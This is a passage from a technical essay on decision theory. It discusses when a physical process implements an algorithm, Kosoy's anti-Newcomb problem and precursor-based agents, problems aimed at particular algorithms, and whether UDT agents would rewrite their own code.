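Chalmers replies that a real implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that don't arise. Whenever the object is in a state paired with A, it must go on to a state paired with B, however it got there. Putnam's rock fails this test, because it might have done something else if a cloud had cooled it at 12:03. The labels also cover only the states that came up in those seven minutes, so if the automaton has further states C and D, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. The rock matches one *trace* of the automaton,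 meaning the states the automaton passes through on one run.

Chalmers shows that this reply is not enough by itself. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Most objects contain something that can serve as each. We can pair A and B with the odd and even ticks when the dial is at 1, and C and D with the odd and even ticks when it is at 2. All the required counterfactuals are then true, because if the dial had been at 2, the rock would have alternated between C and D. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input.

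It is harder to argue that a rock implements an automaton with inputs and outputs, because the rock must at least respond to each input with the right output. But an object that does so, and also has a dial and records all its inputs, implements every automaton with those responses. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that returns 0 for every number. If it has a dial and records its inputs, it implements a machine that tests whether each number is prime and then returns 0 anyway. By the same reasoning, a machine that always takes one box could count as running any agent that always takes one box, however much that agent deliberates.

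Chalmers therefore adds a requirement about internal structure. He describes a program's state as a list of components, like the cells of a computer's memory, and requires a separate physical part for each component. Whatever combination of states these parts are in, they must affect one another as the program specifies. If a program's memory has 100 cells that can each be on or off, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Rocks, like nearly all objects, lack parts that would respond correctly to all of them.

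Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that, over a limited time, every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. This may matter for a theory of consciousness, if one thinks that what a brain would have done in other circumstances can't affect what it feels now. It matters less for an agent making a decision, because someone has to know the trace of the agent's run to pair a rock's states with it, and by then the agent's output is already known.

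Chalmers's requirements are stricter than a decision-maker needs. Suppose a predictor filmed the agent choosing in an earlier run with the same input, and now watches the film to make its forecast. The film doesn't implement the agent, because it would show the same thing whatever input the agent received today. But since the agent is deterministic, the film shows it taking one box if and only if it takes one box now. Someone who accepts the matching premise should treat this forecast like one from a live simulation.

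### Calculators with different notations

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues against FDT using the problem of determining which algorithm a physical process implements. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign wherever the ordinary one would not, and omits it wherever the ordinary one would show it. For 2 + 3, the ordinary calculator shows 5 and the foreign one shows −5. If the foreign minus sign means what ours does, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If people there write a minus sign in front of positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm.

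MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which of these interpretations is true, because there are only two physical processes that we can interpret in different ways. The same would apply to the predictor in Newcomb's problem. FDT recommends taking one box if we interpret the predictor's machinery as running the agent's algorithm, and both boxes if we interpret it as running a different one.

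He also worries that too many processes will count as running the algorithm. If a process in the US economy happened to share the structure of the agent's algorithm, an agent that supposed a different output would also have to suppose a different economy. The change in the economy could affect the value of the outcome far more than the contents of two boxes. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a post from June 2026, raises the calculator objection again.

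One reply to MacAskill's essay is that the two calculators are *isomorphic*, meaning we can turn one into the other by relabelling its outputs. A simulation that returns "une boîte" when the agent returns "one box" is just as useful to a predictor as one that answers in English. The agent and its simulation may also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but these differences don't affect what is in the boxes.

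This reply deals with the calculators, but Putnam's rock also matches the agent after relabelling, so the reply needs a limit on which relabellings are allowed. In *Algorithmic Similarity*, LukasM (2019) argues that FDT needs a theory of this limit, and gives a version of Putnam's argument that uses a bucket of water. Such a theory would also have to cover processes that contain the agent's algorithm as part of a larger algorithm.

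In a comment on that post, Vanessa Kosoy proposes that a process runs a computation if a short and fast program can decode the computation from it. The foreign calculator easily qualifies, since the decoder only has to change a sign. By this test, a waterfall doesn't simulate a human being, because no short and fast program could decode the human from it. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* makes the related point that one can pair consecutive integers with the steps of any computation, but this only lists the steps, and the integers contribute nothing to the computation. Petroncini, in *Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, adds that engineers fix the pairing between a processor's voltages and its bits before the processor runs anything, while someone has to construct the pairing for the rock afterwards.

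Kosoy accepts that her test makes implementation a matter of degree. LukasM worries that the result could depend on how we describe the waterfall mathematically. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, once imagined turning a human into a rock by a long series of tiny steps, and found no good place to draw a line. He expects implementation to be either a brute fact about the world or subjective, like an agent's prior probabilities.

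### What an agent needs to know about a predictor

An agent in Newcomb's problem needs to know how the contents of box 2 depend on its choice, but it may not need to know whether the predictor implements its algorithm. Suppose the predictor uses foreign notation, so it runs −agent() and fills box 2 if the result is −1. The agent can prove that box 2 is full exactly when it takes one box, as it can with the predictor that runs 3 − agent(). The proof is the same whatever the minus sign means to the predictor's builders.

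Putnam's rock isn't a problem for this view either. Suppose the agent receives a bonus if the rock is warm at 12:07. It can work out the rock's temperature from the laws of physics without considering its own output, so it expects the same bonus whichever box it takes. Matching the rock to a run that returns 2 instead of 1 would require labelling the rock's states differently, but relabelling them wouldn't change its temperature.

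The same is true of the economy, unless some part of it depends on a process whose output the agent can prove equal to its own. That process would be a copy of the agent, even if it didn't look like one, and someone who accepts the matching premise should take it into account. If Chalmers is right about how rare such structure is, a copy of a complicated agent will almost never arise by accident.

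A commenter who had edited Levinstein and Soares's paper defends FDT by arguing that a simulation is just a realistic way to make a prediction depend on a decision. In his view, the agent should ask whether the predictor uses features that the agent controls through its decision.

This also gives an answer for predictors that simulate nobody. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. He objects that FDT would recommend taking both boxes here, although the intuition for taking one box was supposed to motivate the theory. Several commenters think taking both is clearly right, because an English agent can't change its nationality by taking one box. Even an EDT agent that knows its nationality and the predictor's method would take both. Demski suggests that there could be a weak link between the agent's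 choice and the prediction if, say, a tenth of Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they all read as children. An agent influenced by the same tale might suppose that if it chose differently, those Scots would too, but this may not be enough to change the prediction.

MacAskill further objects that FDT makes the right choice change too abruptly. In his example, a simple physical cause of both the agent's choice and the contents of the box gradually becomes more complicated until it resembles a predictor. At some point, a tiny change would switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one. But if dependence comes in degrees, a sudden switch is unsurprising. Let d be the amount by which taking one box raises the probability that box 2 is full. Taking one box then gains an expected $1,000,000 × d and costs $1,000, so it is better if d is greater than 0.001. The expected payoffs change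 smoothly with d, but the better choice switches at that threshold, just as a traveler's choice between two similar hotels can switch when one becomes slightly cheaper.

It is hard to say where d comes from. If the agent counts every correlation, it follows EDT and refrains from smoking in the smoking lesion problem. An agent that searches for proofs counts only what it can derive from its own code and the world's, but a physical agent can rarely prove much about its surroundings. Demski thinks that what would follow from a different output may be partly subjective, as prior probabilities are. He grants that less indeterminacy is still better, and that an acceptable account must exclude the economy. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, also accepts that FDT may be underdefined, and sketches a version meant to avoid the problems that MacAskill and Schwarz raise.

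Some arguments in this area need more than predictive links. A CDT agent may take one box because it thinks it could be the simulation, which requires a view about which processes it could be. Demski thinks he already needs facts about which computations are running, to reason about such uncertainty and about which beings suffer. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* objects that a person can know they aren't the simulation, because they are conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. This would block the CDT agent's argument, but the two outputs would still be linked. If a program takes both boxes because it concludes that it is conscious, an accurate simulation of it reaches the same conclusion and also takes both.

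### A predictor that simulates someone else

Even if we know exactly which programs are running where, an agent's own code may be the wrong guide to what its choice affects. In *Identity and quining in UDT*, Kosoy describes the *anti-Newcomb problem*. The predictor fills the boxes as usual, but it simulates an agent that follows UDT, whoever is playing:

```python
def anti_newcomb():
    box1 = 1000
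    box2 = 1000000 if udt_agent() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 1:
        return box2
    return box1 + box2
```

If the player is the UDT agent, agent() and udt_agent() are the same program, so this is the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, because the simulated UDT agent still takes one box and so box 2 is full.

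The blogger drnickbone earlier posed a similar problem for timeless decision theory. Kosoy thinks the problem shows that UDT agents use too little information to identify themselves. They find themselves in the world by quining, and treat anything with the same code as part of what they control. But the people who build an agent usually know where it is, for example inside a particular robot. She asks why the agent should take itself to be something else that happens to have the same code. She doesn't regard the problem as an argument for CDT, which still does badly in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

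### Choosing as the programmer would

Kosoy's remedy has the agent consider its origin. A program P, the *precursor*, produces the agent A, the *successor*. The precursor may stand for a programmer, or for an earlier version of the agent that rewrote itself. A third program, the universe, returns the utility.

Under UDT, the agent evaluates a policy by supposing that its own code A follows it. In Kosoy's simplest change, the agent instead supposes that whatever program P produces follows that policy. The agent then doesn't need to refer to its own code, so this rule also works for agents that can't read theirs.

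This simple rule can fail if the predictor simulates an agent that also follows it. The successor may suspect that P produces such an agent. Supposing that P's program takes one box then gives the successor evidence that the simulated agent does too, so the successor may decide to take one box. Kosoy considers this a mistake, because the prediction doesn't depend on what P builds.

She therefore has the successor suppose that P produces a *lookup table*, a program that only lists an output for every input. A lookup table doesn't reason, so its output is no evidence about what an agent that reasons would do. The rule gives these results:

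- In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the predictor simulates whatever P built. A table that takes one box would get $1,000,000 and a table that takes both would get $1,000, so the successor takes one box.
- In the anti-Newcomb problem, the predictor simulates a UDT agent, so box 2 is full in either case. A table that takes one box would get $1,000,000 and a table that takes both would get $1,001,000, so the successor takes both.

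A lookup table for an input of only 100 bits would need about 10³⁰ entries. Kosoy therefore also considers letting the successor suppose that P produced some ordinary program. But the best program might itself follow this rule, and the search could then go on forever. To prevent this, she has the successor spend the first part of the available time looking for the best program and the second part running it. To make the comparison accurate, the successor supposes that P produced a program that does nothing during the first part. The drawback is that the successor ignores its actual input until the search is over.

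A faster method is to consider only the input received. The successor supposes that P's program begins with a line such as "if the input is i, return o", and picks the best o. This fails in problems like counterfactual mugging, where the payoff depends on what the agent would have done with a different input. Kosoy's last version reintroduces quining: the successor imagines this line at the top of its own code. Runs with other inputs then share the rest of the code and can take each other into account. She hopes this is enough for them to coordinate, because they all have the same goal.

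Wei Dai raised a problem that affects all these versions. A successor with more computing power than P could simulate P and learn what it produced. It would then have to evaluate suppositions it knew to be false, just as an FDT agent must when it already knows its own output. Kosoy suggested estimating the expected utilities with only as much computing power as P had, and using the rest to search more options, but said she needed to think more about it. Another commenter thought that her rules did not address the main problem of how to reason about such suppositions.

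### Penalties aimed at one algorithm

The same commenter objected to the anti-Newcomb problem because one can construct a similar problem against any algorithm. For example, the predictor could simulate an agent that uses XDT, a name for whatever decision theory is correct. Kosoy thinks XDT should then take both boxes and get $1,000. The commenter replied that an XDT agent could get $1,000,000 by taking one box, since the simulated XDT agent would do the same.

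They disagree about what makes an algorithm correct. Kosoy considers an algorithm correct if a rational precursor could do no better by building a different one. If XDT took one box here, box 2 would be full, and a precursor could get $1,001,000 by building a program that takes both, so XDT would not be correct. If XDT takes both, box 2 is empty, and no program gets more than $1,000. Kosoy's precursor treats the simulated agent's act as fixed, much as a causal theorist treats a copy's act as fixed when defending defection. Someone who rejects that defence because defectors end up poorer may also be dissatisfied with $1,000 here.

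A more extreme example is a world in which a proton beam destroys every machine running a certain algorithm before the machine can act. The algorithm does badly there, but so would any other algorithm if the beam targeted it instead. Kosoy doesn't require an algorithm to succeed in such a world, because the machine's decisions make no difference. She wants it to do well on *decision-determined* problems, which Yudkowsky's 2010 paper defines as those in which the payoff depends only on the agent's decisions and not on how it reaches them.

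Even this class includes problems aimed at a particular algorithm. Suppose a predictor simulates XDT and penalises any agent that makes the same decision. If XDT is deterministic, it always incurs the penalty, and other agents can avoid it. Kosoy therefore lets the agent choose at random. If XDT picks each of two options half the time, independently in every run, every agent matches the simulation half the time, so none does better than XDT.

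A commenter pointed out that a predictor could also learn an agent's probabilities and penalise those. Kosoy replied that if the predictor penalises particular probabilities, the agent can choose others. She conceded a harder case, in which the predictor runs many copies of the agent and many copies of XDT, and penalises the agent if the two sets of results are similar. To avoid this, the precursor could give the agent a random password that all its copies share but nobody else can use. If the password determines the choice, all copies of one agent make the same choice, while a separately created XDT agent has a different password and chooses differently half the time.

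In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the predictor copies the password along with the agent and can still forecast the choice, so the password doesn't defeat the purpose of having a predictor, contrary to what the commenter thought. But Kosoy's defence doesn't work for problems in which the predictor can read the password.

MacAskill has a similar complaint about FDT. Its supporters say it does best on "fair" problems, but he thinks this argument is weak if they can't define that class. Demski offers a definition for a simpler setting, where the problem is a tree of chance events and a single player's decisions. Such a tree can't represent a penalty for how the player thinks, and UDT chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility at the start.

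However, the anti-Newcomb problem can be drawn as two different trees. The best strategy is to take one box if the simulated UDT agent's choice counts as one of the player's own decisions, and to take both if it counts as a fixed feature of the world. UDT and Kosoy's rule differ on which tree is right, and drawing the problem as a tree doesn't settle that.

### Copies with a different origin

An agent that identifies itself by origin may fail to cooperate with an exact copy. Kosoy replies that this depends on where the copy came from. If someone copied the successor, or copied the precursor and used the copy to build another successor, the other agent would have the same policy as whatever agent the original precursor built. Both programs then cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma and each get a payoff of 2. She adds that the version of her rule with divided time can also cooperate with an ordinary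 UDT agent by choosing to run a UDT agent.

The result is different if the other program has the same code by coincidence. What this agent's precursor builds then doesn't affect what the other program does, so a precursor that wants a high payoff builds a defector. Both programs reason this way, so both defect and get 1 each. Kosoy accepts this result, and argues that even a precursor that follows UDT would not build a UDT agent for such a game. CliqueBot would recognise the identical text and cooperate, whatever its origin.

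Each way of identifying oneself does better in some cases. Two UDT agents that match by coincidence get 2 each, whereas Kosoy's agents get 1 each. In the anti-Newcomb problem, Kosoy's agent gets $1,000 more than a UDT agent.

Looking at origins also leaves us asking which other programs count as running the precursor, because two successors can cooperate only if their precursors' outputs depend on each other. Dai considered a related case in which most agents in the universe follow UDT. These agents may be willing to cooperate with a random stranger, so a designer who doesn't yet follow UDT might do better by building a defector. He noted that under Kosoy's rule, what the new agent does depends on how strongly its designer's choices correlate with those of the other agents' designers.

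If the precursor is a human programmer, it is also unrealistic to expect her to write a formal model of herself into the agent. Kosoy planned to use a generic precursor instead, an average over all theories of physics that contain a formal description of the agent's hardware.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that rewrites itself no longer has the same source text as its old copies. If it identifies itself by text, it must treat those copies as different agents, even if it only changed a variable name. If it identifies itself by provable equivalence, it can still recognise them as long as the rewrite didn't change its outputs. If it identifies itself by origin, it can treat the version before the rewrite as its precursor. Kosoy thinks the earlier version has good reason to record this relationship in its successor.

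*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves that, given policy fairness, an agent that follows the policy-choosing form of UDT never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. For every policy that involves rewriting, there is another in which the agent only pretends to rewrite itself and then acts as the new code would have done. Policy fairness is the assumption that two such policies have the same expected utility. The theorem follows because the agent can always choose the policy without the rewriting.

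Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because otherwise the world could simply punish agents for leaving their code alone. The anti-Newcomb problem violates policy fairness. Suppose a UDT agent can rewrite itself before the game, while the predictor simulates the original code playing the game without that opportunity:

| What the UDT agent does | What the simulated agent does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
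| Keeps its code and takes one box | Takes one box | $1,000,000 |
| Keeps its code and takes both boxes | Takes both boxes | $1,000 |
| Rewrites itself to take both boxes | Takes one box | $1,001,000 |

In the last two rows, the player takes both boxes, but the payoffs differ by $1,000,000. The UDT agent therefore prefers to rewrite itself. Rewriting itself wouldn't gain it anything with an ordinary predictor that also foresaw the rewriting, because that predictor would leave box 2 empty. An agent that follows Kosoy's rule doesn't need to rewrite itself here, since it already takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

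Policy fairness isn't enough for the first form of UDT, which chooses one output at a time. Such an agent might want to rewrite itself so that its responses to different inputs fit together, as in Dai's problem with the numbered copies. Demski and colleagues prove that the agent has no reason to rewrite itself without such coordination failures. They also prove a more demanding theorem, in which the agent knows which decision rule it will follow later but not which actions it will take. This theorem covers only rewrites that change the response to a single observation. It also requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding the move.
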